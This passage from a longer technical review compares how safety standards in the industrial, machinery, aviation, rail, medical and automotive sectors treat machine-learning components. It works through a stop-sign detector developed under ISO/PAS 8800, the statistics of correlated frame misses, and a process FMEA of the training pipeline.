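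The *usage level* describes what the AI does.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A network that triggers a robot's protective stop |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, but cannot make such decisions | Diagnostics |
| B1 | A development tool for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that generates part of the function |
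| B2 | A development tool for a function that cannot | A tool that helps to design a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but affects it indirectly | A controller that changes how often the safety system has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | Software in a sandbox |

The *technology class* describes how far existing standards suffice. In class I, engineers can develop and review the AI under those standards. In class II, they can do so only partly, but can find additional methods to cover the rest. In class III, nobody yet knows methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently. Isolated AI at level D can belong to any class, because the isolation protects the safety function. Such AI may also keep learning during use, while at all other levels the report allows only learning that ends before the product goes into service.

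A single component can contain elements of more than one class. The C++ libraries that run a neural network are ordinary software, which puts them in class I, while the network itself is more likely to be in class II or III. In one worked example, the report places a car's camera system at level A1 and in class II because suitable methods are available. The boundary between classes II and III therefore depends partly on the developer. Two companies could use the same network, and the one with the more convincing checks could claim class II.

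The same example includes a sample data specification, which covers the amount of data, object classes, weather, geography, backgrounds and the division into training, validation and test sets. Two people independently label the lane boundaries in each image, and a third relabels a random 10 percent. The specification also limits image collection to daytime, which would not suit a car that drives at night.

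### FMEA "at the process level"

The report has a short clause on analysing how a model is developed. It says that engineers can apply FMEA "at the process level", to functions or to individual elements, and gives offline model training as an example. The purpose, as in Annex G of the 2019 predecessor of ISO 21448, is to eliminate sources of bias. The clause also refers to classification FMEA, a variant for perception systems that sort objects into classes.

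The preceding clause covers *fault models*, which group many real causes under one simplified fault so that analysts can examine a whole system. For example, "wrong label" could stand for a tired labeller, an unclear instruction or a bug in the labelling program. To build the model, the team describes the elements of the system and looks for the failure modes of each, for instance with HAZOP guide words. For machine learning, the report lists the datasets, the model, the learning process, and the connection between the machine-learning life cycle and the safety life cycle. It again suggests a process FMEA for that connection.

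An annex considers whether each method in IEC 61508-3 suits AI. It keeps all four methods of failure analysis and notes that the analysis should also cover data engineering. For two systems that check each other, it advises different training data as well as different software. Different training data would help with the pedestrian detectors that both learned from summer images.

Like Annex G, the clause on process FMEA has no worksheet or rating scales. It is mostly useful to an engineer who wants to do such an analysis and has to convince a manager or assessor that it belongs in the safety work.

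### TS 22440 and the third edition of IEC 61508

ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, is a technical specification, so it can contain requirements. According to DIN, the German standards body, part 1 will set requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and for AI used to develop safety functions. Engineers are meant to use it together with the functional safety standard for their field. ISO/IEC registered part 1 as a project in May 2024. Part 3, which contains examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft still needs another ballot before publication, so TR 5469 is probably still the only published text in December 2026.

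The third edition of IEC 61508 is closer to completion. IEC had the enquiry results for the draft of part 1 by May 2025. Part 2 reached the formal approval stage on 29 May 2026, and IEC scheduled its final draft for 21 August. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. The 2010 edition applies until then.

IEC lists a clarification about AI among the main changes. In the draft of part 1 that the British standards body BSI released for comment, the standard applies to class I software, and to class II software in combination with TS 22440. The draft offers no such route for class III software, although engineers can still assign a SIL to the hardware that runs it. A manufacturer with a neural network in a safety function would need both documents. If IEC publishes the third edition before TS 22440 is ready, the standard will refer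 to requirements that have not yet been published.

### Machinery: ISO 12100

ISO 12100 is the basic safety standard for machines such as presses, saws and packaging robots. The designer first sets the limits of the machine, including its intended use and the ways people might misuse it. The designer then identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risk of each, and reduces it, preferably by making the design itself safe, for example by limiting the force of a robot arm. Guards and protective devices come next, and warnings and instructions last. ISO 12100 leaves the choice of analysis technique to the designer and has no integrity levels of its own. If a guard depends on electronics, the designer uses other standards to assign it a SIL or a "performance level" from a to e, with stricter requirements at higher levels.

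ISO (2021) extended this to machine learning in a short technical report, ISO/TR 22100-5. Some uses raise no new safety issue, such as when a packaging robot learns to fit boxes of different sizes onto a pallet within fixed limits on size and weight. Others change how the machine behaves, and the designer has to consider them in the risk assessment.

The report applies only to machine learning that has to stay within specified limits, and it excludes safety systems that use AI, such as a learned sensor that detects a hand near a blade. TR 5469 covers those systems because it deals with guards and protective devices. A company that builds a learned saw controller and a learned hand detector would therefore need a different technical report for each, even if the same engineers trained both on the same images.

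### Aviation: from failure condition to assurance level

Safety assessment for airliners follows ARP4761A, a recommended practice from the engineering society SAE, which published the current version in December 2023. EUROCAE, the European organisation for aviation equipment standards, publishes the equivalent document as ED-135.

The assessment begins before anyone has chosen an architecture. In a *functional hazard assessment*, engineers list the aircraft's functions, consider how each could fail, and rate the effect. In a preliminary safety assessment, they then use methods such as fault trees to check whether a proposed design can meet the resulting targets. Later they check the finished design, using failure rates for the parts from FMEA. They also look for common causes, such as a burst tyre that cuts two hydraulic lines.

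The severity of a failure condition determines both the permitted probability and the *development assurance level* (DAL).

| Severity | Permitted probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Below 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | Below 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Below 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Below 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | No limit | E |

The DAL sets how rigorous development must be. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, has 26 objectives at level D and 71 at level A.

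Suppose a learned camera system finds the runway for an automatic landing. If it shuts down and warns the pilots, they can fly another approach, and the team might rate the failure as major. If it gives a wrong position just above the ground without a warning, people may die, so the team rates that failure as catastrophic and the function starts at level A. The team may be able to justify a lower level for the camera system if an independent system, such as satellite navigation, would catch the error.

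A billion flight hours is about 114,000 years. Nobody can test a model for that long, and accuracy is not usually measured per flight hour. A detector that finds the runway in 99.9 percent of images may still miss it in hundreds of images in a row during one landing in low sun, because its errors are not independent. An error rate per image therefore can't be converted into a rate per flight hour without knowing how the errors cluster.

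### Aviation's additions for machine learning

SAE and EUROCAE are writing a process standard (ARP6983/ED-324) for aeronautical products that use AI. Thomas and Conrad (2025) report in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* that its publication had slipped past the end of 2024 and that it was still unpublished in January 2025.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It sets out *learning assurance*, with objectives for collecting, labelling and checking data and for training and verifying the model. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on a regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, as a first step towards formal specifications. Learning assurance addresses the training process directly,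 but a developer could meet its objectives without listing the ways each step might fail.

### A search for human-made faults

Before these documents existed, a group of French engineers from companies including Airbus, Renault, Thales and the railway operator SNCF tried to analyse the training process much as one would in a process FMEA. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) observed that the assurance standards for aircraft, cars and trains had no objectives for activities such as collecting data or choosing a model.

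They defined a development fault as a human action, including a choice, that could affect the safety of the system. This distinguishes such faults from the wrong answers that any learned model gives. They planned to go through every engineering activity, from specifying the function and acquiring the data to choosing the initial weights, the optimisation method and the software framework. For each activity, they would identify the possible faults, trace their consequences, and find ways to prevent, detect or mitigate them.

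In their example, an engineer sets all the weights of a neural network to zero before training. All the neurons in a layer then receive identical corrections, or none at all, so they never learn to detect different things. The remedy would be guidance on choosing initial weights, plus a check to detect the mistake.

The group found it "intractable in practice" to trace the effects of such faults on the safety of the whole system, because training is too complex and opaque. Instead, it traced their effects on eight intermediate properties, such as data quality, robustness and verifiability. Engineers can often tell that a choice will make a model less robust, even if nobody can estimate how many accidents that would cause.

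This is a serious difficulty for process FMEA, because a team that does not know a failure's effect cannot rate its severity or calculate a risk priority number. The difficulty varies by step. An engineer can trace the effect of missing winter images to a pedestrian in the snow, since the gap corresponds to a situation on the road. A poor choice of optimisation method does not correspond to any particular situation and might make the model slightly worse everywhere. The French result is therefore a better argument against rating the choice of an optimiser than against analysing the data.

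The group also looked for non-learned technology that had been certified despite similar problems. It considered complex computer processors because nobody outside the manufacturer fully understands them, but the comparison did not help much. Aviation authorities accept these processors partly because millions of identical chips have run for years in other products, and a model trained for one aircraft has no such history.

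### Rail: EN 50126 and driverless trains

In European rail, EN 50126 sets out the overall process for reliability, availability, maintainability and safety. EN 50129 covers electronic signalling systems and lists hazard-analysis methods, including fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP. EN 50716 (2023) covers software and replaced EN 50128. As in IEC 61508, the requirements are stricter at higher SILs, and an independent assessor has to examine the safety case.

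An EU regulation adds a *common safety method* for judging whether a change to the railway is acceptable. Delseny and colleagues explain that the method prescribes no particular analysis technique. The railway company can follow a recognised code of practice, compare the new system with a similar one already in use, or estimate the risk explicitly.

Thomas and Conrad examined how these options would work for a driverless train that uses a learned system to watch the track. The system must recognise dangerous objects in the space the train will pass through, and people who are in that space or close enough for the moving train to draw them in. It must also avoid unnecessary emergency braking.

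No industry has a generally accepted code of practice for safety-critical machine learning. Existing driverless trains can't serve as a reference for most purposes, since they are mainly metros on protected tracks where people and fallen trees seldom appear. A human driver might serve instead, but engineers disagree about how good drivers are. Simply assuming that a driver makes one error in 1,000 hours leads to strict requirements for the machine. Yet a study that Thomas and Conrad cite found that drivers could avoid only 30 percent of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility, because a train often needs more distance to stop than the driver can see.

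The remaining option is explicit estimation, which has produced widely different results. One analysis assigned SIL 1 to various automated driving functions and up to SIL 3 in exceptional cases. The German research project safe.trAIn settled on a 1 percent probability of failure on demand, which allows the system to miss one dangerous obstacle in a hundred.

Rail standards offer little guidance on learned components. EN 50128 accepted AI for tasks such as predicting faults, but only in software without a safety integrity requirement. EN 50716 mentions AI but doesn't explain when or how to use it. Thomas and Conrad propose dividing the operational design domain into many small parts, such as a curve in fog, and checking that the training data represent each part and that the model works there. This check would reveal, for example, that the training data included no winter conditions. They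 estimate that a carefully developed learned component might reach the lowest level of integrity or slightly more. Meeting a stricter level would require architectural measures, such as adding a conventional system that checks the learned one.

A manufacturer whose technology does not fit the EU's technical specifications for trains can apply for approval as an "innovative solution". It sends a list of the discrepancies to the European Commission, which may consult the EU Agency for Railways. If the Commission agrees, the missing specifications and assessment methods are then developed. This route is open to any new technology and has no requirements for training data.

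### Medical devices: ISO 14971

Manufacturers of medical devices follow ISO 14971 (2019). They identify hazards in intended use and foreseeable misuse, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them, and keep collecting information after the device is on sale. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk. The standard doesn't require a particular technique, but its companion guidance, ISO/TR 24971, describes several, including FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP. A separate standard, IEC 62304, sorts software into classes A to C. Class C, for software whose failure could kill or seriously injure someone, requires the most development work.

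In 2023, British and American standards bodies published BS/AAMI 34971, which gives guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. It goes through the steps of ISO 14971 and gives examples of hazards that arise from data, such as incomplete records or a patient group that the training set barely represents. A manufacturer that follows the guidance will consider faults in the data but need not analyse the training process step by step.

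### A process FMEA in a clinic

A hospital that buys an AI system cannot see how the vendor trained the model. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, proposed that hospitals analyse the workflow around the model, using a method that the American Association of Physicists in Medicine developed for radiotherapy. The team maps the process, carries out a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of its steps, builds a fault tree from the worst outcome, and uses the results to design its quality checks.

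They first demonstrated why good test results are not enough. They trained a network to outline the liver in CT scans from a set of 131 patients, and it performed well on the test data. Then they altered a scan by a standard recipe:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ C(f(x), y))

Here x is the scan, f(x) is the model's outline, y is the correct outline, and C measures the error. The gradient ∇ₓ C shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would increase the error. The recipe shifts each pixel by a tiny amount ε in the direction that increases the error. A person would hardly notice the change, but the outline became clearly worse. Few people will attack a hospital scanner in this way, so such images are mainly useful as a stress test.

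The example workflow has a scanner, a model that marks suspected tumours, and physicians who interpret the result and choose a treatment. The AAPM's occurrence scale runs from 1, for failures in under 0.01 percent of cases, to 10, for failures in over 5 percent. Its detection scale runs from a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that a failure goes unnoticed to a more than 1 in 5 chance.

| Failure mode | Cause | O | S | D | RPN |
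|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model prediction | Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Faulty model prediction | Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Faulty model prediction | Non-robust model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Faulty interpretation | Human error | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |
| Faulty interpretation | Faulty model output | 6 | 10 | 2 | 120 |

The non-robust model has by far the highest RPN. Mercolli and colleagues stress that the ratings only illustrate the method and that such ratings are subjective. But the occurrence scale itself fits learned models badly, because it gives a 10 both to a model that is wrong on 6 percent of scans and to one that is wrong on 40 percent. The scale comes from radiotherapy, where a failure in one treatment out of twenty would be unacceptable, whereas many useful models make mistakes that often. If the hospital rated the occurrence of its non-robust model at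 10 instead of 3, the RPN would rise from 240 to 800.

In the fault tree, an AND gate joins the wrong output to the physicians' failure to notice it, so the patient gets the wrong prescription only if both happen. The hospital can therefore concentrate its checks on the physicians' review and lower the detection rating of the model in a second round. Mercolli and colleagues see this as a way to use even an unreliable model safely, although they would rather not depend on a single barrier. They also recommend that the hospital test the model regularly on its own images, including corrupted ones.

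The gate gives less protection if the physicians come to rely on the model, and a hospital that buys the model to save them time gives them a reason to look less closely. Suppose the model is wrong in 5 percent of cases and physicians overlook 2 percent of its mistakes. One patient in 1,000 is then at risk. If the physicians grow used to a model that is nearly always right and overlook 20 percent of its mistakes, the risk rises to one in 100, even though the model has not changed.

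A single row, "non-robust model", covers everything that could go wrong in training. Missing patient groups, wrong labels and a badly chosen test set would all fall under it, and the hospital could do little about any of them. Mercolli and colleagues therefore want vendors to share their robustness tests and risk evaluations with the clinics that use their products.

### The sectors compared

The last column concerns a systematic analysis of how the steps of training could fail, as distinct from general requirements for data quality.

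| Sector | Main documents | Methods named | Analysis of the training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | IEC 61508 (2010), TR 5469 | Fault tree, event tree, cause-consequence diagram, software functional failure analysis; TR 5469 adds process FMEA and HAZOP | Absent from IEC 61508, suggested in TR 5469 |
| Machinery | ISO 12100, ISO/TR 22100-5 | Risk assessment, with the technique left open | Absent from ISO 12100 |
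| Aviation | ARP4761A, EASA concept paper | Functional hazard assessment, fault tree, FMEA, common cause analysis | Absent from ARP4761A; EASA sets objectives for data and training |
| Rail | EN 50126, EN 50129, EN 50716 | Fault tree, FMEA, HAZOP | Absent |
| Medical | ISO 14971, BS/AAMI 34971 | FMEA, fault tree and HAZOP, in companion guidance | Not required; guidance recommends considering faults in the data |

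## A stop-sign detector developed under ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 sets out what a manufacturer has to achieve with a learned component but leaves most of the method open. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) illustrates one method by taking a traffic-sign detector through development, with requirements that concentrate on stop signs. Richard Hawkins works on safety cases at the University of York, and BSI published his document a month after ISO/PAS 8800. He covers a single pass through the process, which a real project would repeat several times. He deals only with functional insufficiencies and assumes that others handle hardware faults and bugs in the computer that runs the model.

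### From the camera to the brakes

The detector is part of an automated vehicle with several parallel channels of information. In the main channel for road signs, a program evens out the light in each camera image, removes noise, and may reject images that are too dark or contain dead pixels. The learned component then draws a box around each object it finds and labels it with a sign type. The results go into an object database, which combines them with data from other channels and tracks each object's position. A decision component uses the database to choose an action, such as braking.

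The learned component can miss a sign, report one that does not exist, or put a real one in the wrong place. An analyst has to ask how the rest of the vehicle responds to each mistake. The database merges and discards objects because its capacity is finite, so a correctly detected sign could still disappear before the car acts on it. Someone must also decide how many images in a row can be rejected before the car has to stop or hand over control.

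The first work product is a definition of the *input space*. One half describes the conditions in which the vehicle must work, using the structure of ISO 34503, a standard for operational design domains. The other half describes the data format, such as image size and resolution. Hawkins expects the team to fill in both halves gradually as it learns what affects the detector.

### From missed signs to frames

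The vehicle's safety engineers decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Hawkins gives no figure. If the engineers allow one miss, for example, and the car passes 200 stop signs in that distance, the probability of missing any given sign must be at most 1/200, or 0.5 percent.

The camera takes many images of each sign, so the car can recognise a sign even if the detector misses some frames. The system architect specifies how many detections the car needs, based on the frame rate and the decision logic. Engineers use the car's maximum speed and its worst braking performance on a bad road to work out how early it needs those detections. Hawkins arrives at three safety requirements.

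| Requirement | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Detect stop signs on the planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres | The car drives into a junction without stopping |
| Where there is no stop sign, report none, with a probability above 99% per frame | The car stops for no reason and another runs into it |
| Report the position within 1.2 metres of the true one | The car brakes for a sign that applies to a different road |

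At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in just under six seconds, during which a camera running at 30 frames a second captures about 170 frames. A detector that misses 5 percent of them misses eight or nine, which is harmless if they are scattered. But a false detection in 1 percent of frames would occur about every three seconds, so the decision component must not brake because of a single frame.

Hawkins does not show how he got 80 metres, but an earlier study with engineers from Bosch gives some of the assumptions behind its distance. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) assumed a car that travels at 60 km/h and loses 20 km/h per second when it brakes comfortably. They concluded that it needs about 50 metres to stop. Steady braking at that rate would take only about 25 metres, so their figure includes a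 margin that they do not explain.

Gauerhof and colleagues also required that the detector miss any given object in at most one in five frames of a sequence. This threshold is lower than Hawkins's 95 percent, but it applies to each sequence separately. Hawkins's requirement can be read as an average over all frames, and a detector could then satisfy it without ever recognising certain signs.

The work products of this stage are the safety requirements, each traceable to the vehicle's requirements, and a list of known insufficiencies with the conditions in which they occur. The vehicle engineers need that list to add other protection.

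### A score for the model

Developers need a number they can calculate on a set of images. Hawkins uses *mean average precision* (mAP), which combines three things. *Precision* is the share of reported signs that are real, and *recall* is the share of real signs that the model reports. A report counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box sufficiently, which developers measure as *intersection over union*:

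IoU = area of overlap / total area covered by the two boxes

The model gives each report a confidence score. If the developers accept reports with lower scores, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve and has a maximum of 1. The first machine-learning requirement is a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90 for stop signs.

That threshold does not guarantee the 95 percent in the safety requirement. A model that finds 90 percent of the signs without any false alarms, and misses the rest, has an average precision of 1 × 0.90 = 0.90. It passes the machine-learning requirement but fails the safety requirement it was derived from. However, Hawkins says that the team must justify the threshold against all three safety requirements, which includes relating the overlap of boxes in an image to metres on the road.

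The second machine-learning requirement is that the model reach the same score in all the listed conditions. These are four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, which make 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations. Hawkins calls the list simplified. It doesn't mention snow, although snow stuck to a sign could count as obscuration.

### What the data have to contain

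The team then writes requirements for the data under four headings: relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. Hawkins gives five examples and describes how the team checked each one. A safety analyst could add the questions in the last column.

| Data requirement | What the team found or did | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Images represent those from the vehicle's own camera | A different camera took them, with comparable performance and the same resolution | Was it at the same height and angle? |
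| All signs are ones found on UK roads | The images came from Germany, so the team removed irrelevant signs | Which UK signs are missing? Does it matter that British traffic drives on the left? |
| Each box contains the whole sign, including hidden parts | The labellers had training, and the team checked random samples | How many of the samples were partly hidden stop signs? |
| Equal numbers of every sign | The team merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and left out surplus speed-limit signs | Should the car react in the same way to all the merged signs? |
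| Every viable combination of conditions | There was too little heavy rain, so the team added synthetic images | Does the synthetic rain resemble what the camera records in real rain? |

The dataset has about 52,000 images in 43 classes. One image of every class in each of the 1,728 combinations of conditions would take 1,728 × 43 = 74,304 images. Some combinations are impossible, but somebody has to decide which ones and write down why, because otherwise any missing combination could be dismissed as not "viable".

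Hawkins doesn't name the dataset, but the description closely matches a public benchmark that Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues made from about ten hours of video (*The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*, 2011). Its 50,000 or so images show only about 1,700 physical signs, with 30 images of each. The camera car drove during the day in March, October and November. If this is the dataset, it has no night images to cover the "dark" condition. Its images are also cut-outs of single signs, which could help train a classifier but not the part of the detector that finds signs in a full frame.

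Stallkamp and colleagues kept all the images of a physical sign in the same subset. Hawkins's team sets aside 20 percent of each class for internal tests, but Hawkins does not say whether images of the same sign stay together. If the team picked images at random, a sign with 30 images would have a 99.9 percent chance of having at least one in the test set (1 − 0.8³⁰). Most of its other images would be in the development set, so the test would mostly measure how well the model recognises signs it was trained on.

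This stage produces a description of the dataset life cycle, the dataset requirements, and evidence from each phase, including safety analyses of the dataset. Hawkins lists these analyses as a work product but does not carry one out. A process FMEA of the data steps could serve as one.

### Choosing a model

The team uses a YOLO ("you only look once") model, a neural network that finds and classifies objects in a single pass. To save time and computing costs, the team starts with a network from an autonomous truck and trains it further. An analyst should ask what the truck network's training data lacked, since the new model may inherit any gaps. A truck's camera may also sit higher than a car's.

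The developers train many candidates and keep those that meet both machine-learning requirements on the internal test data. From these they choose a *Pareto optimal* one, meaning no other candidate has fewer misses without having more false alarms. Several candidates can qualify, so the developers have to judge how bad a missed sign in one frame is compared with a false alarm. They record the choice and their reasons in a development log. The other work products are the architecture, a description of the development process, and the trained component.

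The winning candidate's score is likely to overstate its performance. If developers compare a hundred models on the same images, the best one probably leads partly because of luck, and they need to test it on new images to find out how much.

### Verification in fog

People who did not work on development create the verification dataset. They add images taken at the extremes of the listed conditions, and images that combine conditions experts consider hard for human drivers or earlier automated vehicles, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. When they cannot get real photographs, they alter existing ones.

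Fog is a particular concern because of the vehicle's sensors. The model is supposed to recognise stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The team uses a method called DeepCert to increase an artificial haze until the model fails. The selected model keeps its mAP of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. Hawkins does not convert this level into metres of visibility or report how well human drivers do, so readers cannot tell whether 0.5 covers the "high" fog in the requirement.

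The development team also used simple mathematical models to add fog to its training data. If the verifiers use the same models, their test may show only that the detector can handle fog generated that way. Having separate teams doesn't prevent this dependence if they share a tool. A comparison with some photographs of real fog would help reveal it.

The work products are a verification report, the integrated system, and a validation report, which covers how the detector performs as part of the vehicle. Hawkins suggests that if the model fails in dense fog, the team might add data, change the design, or renegotiate the requirement so that the car operates only up to a certain level of fog.

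### Ten missed frames in a row

Suppose the car has ten frames in which to recognise a stop sign, and drives past only if the detector misses all ten. The detector misses 5 percent of frames. If the misses are independent, like rolls of a die, the probability of ten in a row is

0.05¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹³

or about one sign in ten trillion.

Now suppose all the misses have the same cause. The training set contained no signs with ivy growing over them, and ivy partly covers 5 percent of the stop signs where the car drives. The detector misses these signs in every frame and never misses any others. It still finds the sign in 95 percent of frames, but the car drives past one stop sign in 20. The car encounters 200 signs per 1,000 miles, so the detector misses ten over that distance, while the engineers allowed one.

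A real detector will usually have both kinds of miss. Let g be the share of signs that fall into the gap and p the probability of missing any other sign in a single frame. Then

P(all ten missed) = g + (1 − g) · p¹⁰

With g at 1 percent and p at 4 percent, the detector finds the sign in about 95 percent of frames and the car misses about 1 percent of signs. If the developers eliminated the scattered misses, bringing p to zero, the score would rise to 99 percent, but the car would still miss 1 percent of signs, because p¹⁰ was already negligible. If they instead closed the gap by adding pictures of overgrown signs, the score would rise by only about one point, but nearly all the danger would disappear. A developer who looks only at the average score would wrongly choose to work on the scattered misses. As with the summer-trained detector, the gap might not even show up in the score.

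Real detectors lie somewhere between these extremes, but there is evidence that their failures persist across frames. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor that uses an object detector's internal activity to detect failures. The monitor was only modestly worse at predicting failures up to 1.5 seconds ahead, or 45 frames at 30 frames a second, than at recognising current ones. This evidence is indirect because the test did not record which object the detector had missed, so successive failures may have involved different objects.

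Long runs of missed detections can be dangerous. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracking software loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash.

Engineers who derive targets for a model often assume independence anyway, to make the calculation possible. Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center does so in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. He starts with a fault tree that allows the detector to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The system confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least 6 of 12 frames. From the binomial distribution, Pai calculates that the detector may miss the sign in up to 12.4 percent of frames, and he sets the limit at 10 percent.

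If misses were independent, a detector at that limit would fail to confirm about 5 signs in 100,000, well within the target. If one gap caused all the misses, it would fail to confirm one sign in ten, 500 times the target. Pai acknowledges that successive frames are not independent. He defends the assumption for setting requirements but says that engineers must verify the detector on correlated data. The requirement for whole signs is therefore essential, because a detector can meet the limit for single frames and still miss far too many signs to be safe.

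One remedy is to calculate the two kinds of miss separately. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) assigns a separate share of the permitted risk to situations in which detection fails, and makes a cautious allowance for correlation in the rest. The developers still have to find out how common those situations are.

Counting signs instead of frames also makes the amount of evidence clearer. To be 95 percent confident that the car misses no more than 0.5 percent of stop signs, a team would have to test it without a miss on about 600 different signs that are representative of the roads it drives on. The German benchmark averages about 40 physical signs per class.

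### Dividing the vehicle's risk

BMW's first level 3 system drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the safety work behind it. They object to ISO/PAS 8800's premise that engineers have already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to divide the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into targets for its components. They argue that this has not happened for level 3 systems, because ISO 21448 suggests such a division but is vague about how to do it.

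The problem is smaller when a human supervises. Engineers can limit how hard the system steers, leave milder errors to the driver, and test the whole car against a target such as one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours. At level 3 and above, the car has to be far more reliable than road tests can practically show.

Werling and colleagues therefore divide the risk by scenario. For a brief event, they calculate the rate of injuries as

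λ_injury = λ_scenario · p_behaviour · p_collision · p_injury

In one of their examples, with simplified numbers, a stopped vehicle sticks out into the lane once every 50 hours of driving. If the car does not react, it always collides, and one collision in ten is fatal. A car that never reacted would therefore have 0.02 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.002 fatal accidents per hour. If the manufacturer allows at most 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per hour from this scenario, the car may fail to react in at most one case in two million.

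Testing the complete car to that level would take about two million successful trials. The design instead has separate radar, camera and lidar channels, and brakes when at least two of the three request it. If each channel fails independently with probability p, the probability that two or more fail together is about 3p². A failure rate of one in 2,500 for each channel (p = 0.0004) would then be enough. A gap shared by two of the training sets would invalidate this calculation, so the developers in the example train the channels on independent datasets. Werling and colleagues also look for causes of failure that different sensors share. For instance, radar and lidar can both have trouble separating a stationary object from the background.

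Hawkins's use case does not answer the objection at the vehicle level. It starts from a permissible number of misses per 1,000 miles, which is already a target for one function, and includes no calculation that derives the figure of 95 percent of frames from it. Hawkins attributes the permissible number of misses to an analysis in line with ISO 26262, but that standard's hazard analysis produces an ASIL. A permitted rate of misses is closer to the acceptance criterion in ISO 21448.

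The use case is more helpful once a target exists, because it connects the target to distances, model scores and data, and allows the target to be revised if the model cannot meet it. The vehicle engineers can then start with a provisional division and correct it, much as Werling and colleagues shift risk between scenarios during development.

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues at York (October 2025) went further in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, which covers a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane. They start with a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for the whole vehicle and allocate 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ of this to the perception system. The perception system fails when its estimate of the car's position in the lane is wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames. They then derive a requirement that the lane-marking detector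 have a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995.

The team makes a real attempt to divide the risk, but one step depends heavily on judgement. The team uses a formula in which errors become more likely as they persist, and calculates that the detector must be right in at least 97.3 percent of frames. It then lowers the requirement to 88.9 percent, citing protection elsewhere in the architecture and offline test results, but gives no calculation connecting the two figures.

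Shahbeigi and colleagues also give no share of the permitted risk to failures caused by gaps in the dataset, because such failures can recur every time the same input appears. They require developers to eliminate these failures during development, and to repeat the safety process if validation finds a reproducible failure.

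## A process FMEA of the training pipeline: the ML FMEA

Engineers from Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck developer, and TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification company, have published a worksheet for the kind of safety analysis that Hawkins lists but does not carry out. In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025) apply a process FMEA to the machine-learning pipeline, treating the pipeline like an assembly line and the trained model like the part it produces.

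They had first looked for a ready-made technique in standards and reports such as ISO 21448 and TR 5469, but found little guidance on how to carry out the analysis. They presented their own version at the SAE World Congress in April 2025 and put the template on GitHub, where anyone can download and change it.

### Eleven steps from request to feedback

The article divides the pipeline into eleven steps and lists 37 possible failures, usually three per step, with suggested controls. The table below gives one failure and its control for each step. *Overfitting* means that a model learns peculiarities of its training images that don't help with new ones. Engineers can check for it by *cross-validation*, training the model several times and holding out a different part of the data each time. *Hyperparameters* are settings that the engineers choose themselves, such as how large a correction the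 algorithm makes at each step of training.

| Step | What the team does | A possible failure | Published control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | Decides what data the model needs | The request is incomplete | Define the problem clearly |
| 2. Collect data | Records images and other data | The data do not match the request | Automate the collection and monitor it |
| 3. Ingest data | Brings all recordings into one store | Camera and lidar recordings are out of step | Time stamps |
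| 4. Validate data | Checks that the data are complete and sound | Corrupt data get into training | Check each record against a fixed format |
| 5. Preprocess data | Cleans and scales the data | Poor handling of missing values causes bias | Standard cleaning procedures |
| 6. Train model | Chooses an algorithm and fits the model | Overfitting | Cross-validation |
| 7. Tune model | Adjusts the hyperparameters | The tuned model does badly on new data | A separate validation set |
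| 8. Analyse model | Studies the model's mistakes | The team relies on a single score | Several scores |
| 9. Deploy model | Moves the model to the vehicle's computer | The team cannot return to an earlier version | A rollback function |
| 10. Validate model | Tests the model on unseen data | The test data depend on the training data | An independent dataset |
| 11. Analyse model feedback | Watches how the model performs in use | Nobody notices that performance is declining | Feedback from the vehicles, with alerts |

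The list has no labelling step, which is a large omission for a stop-sign detector. If the labellers' instructions are wrong, the model learns the mistake. The article discusses labels only under preprocessing, where it mentions a healthcare technique for cleaning up unreliable ones.

### The worksheet

Schmitt and colleagues changed four of the usual FMEA columns and kept the rest, including the effect, the three ratings, the risk priority number and the person responsible.

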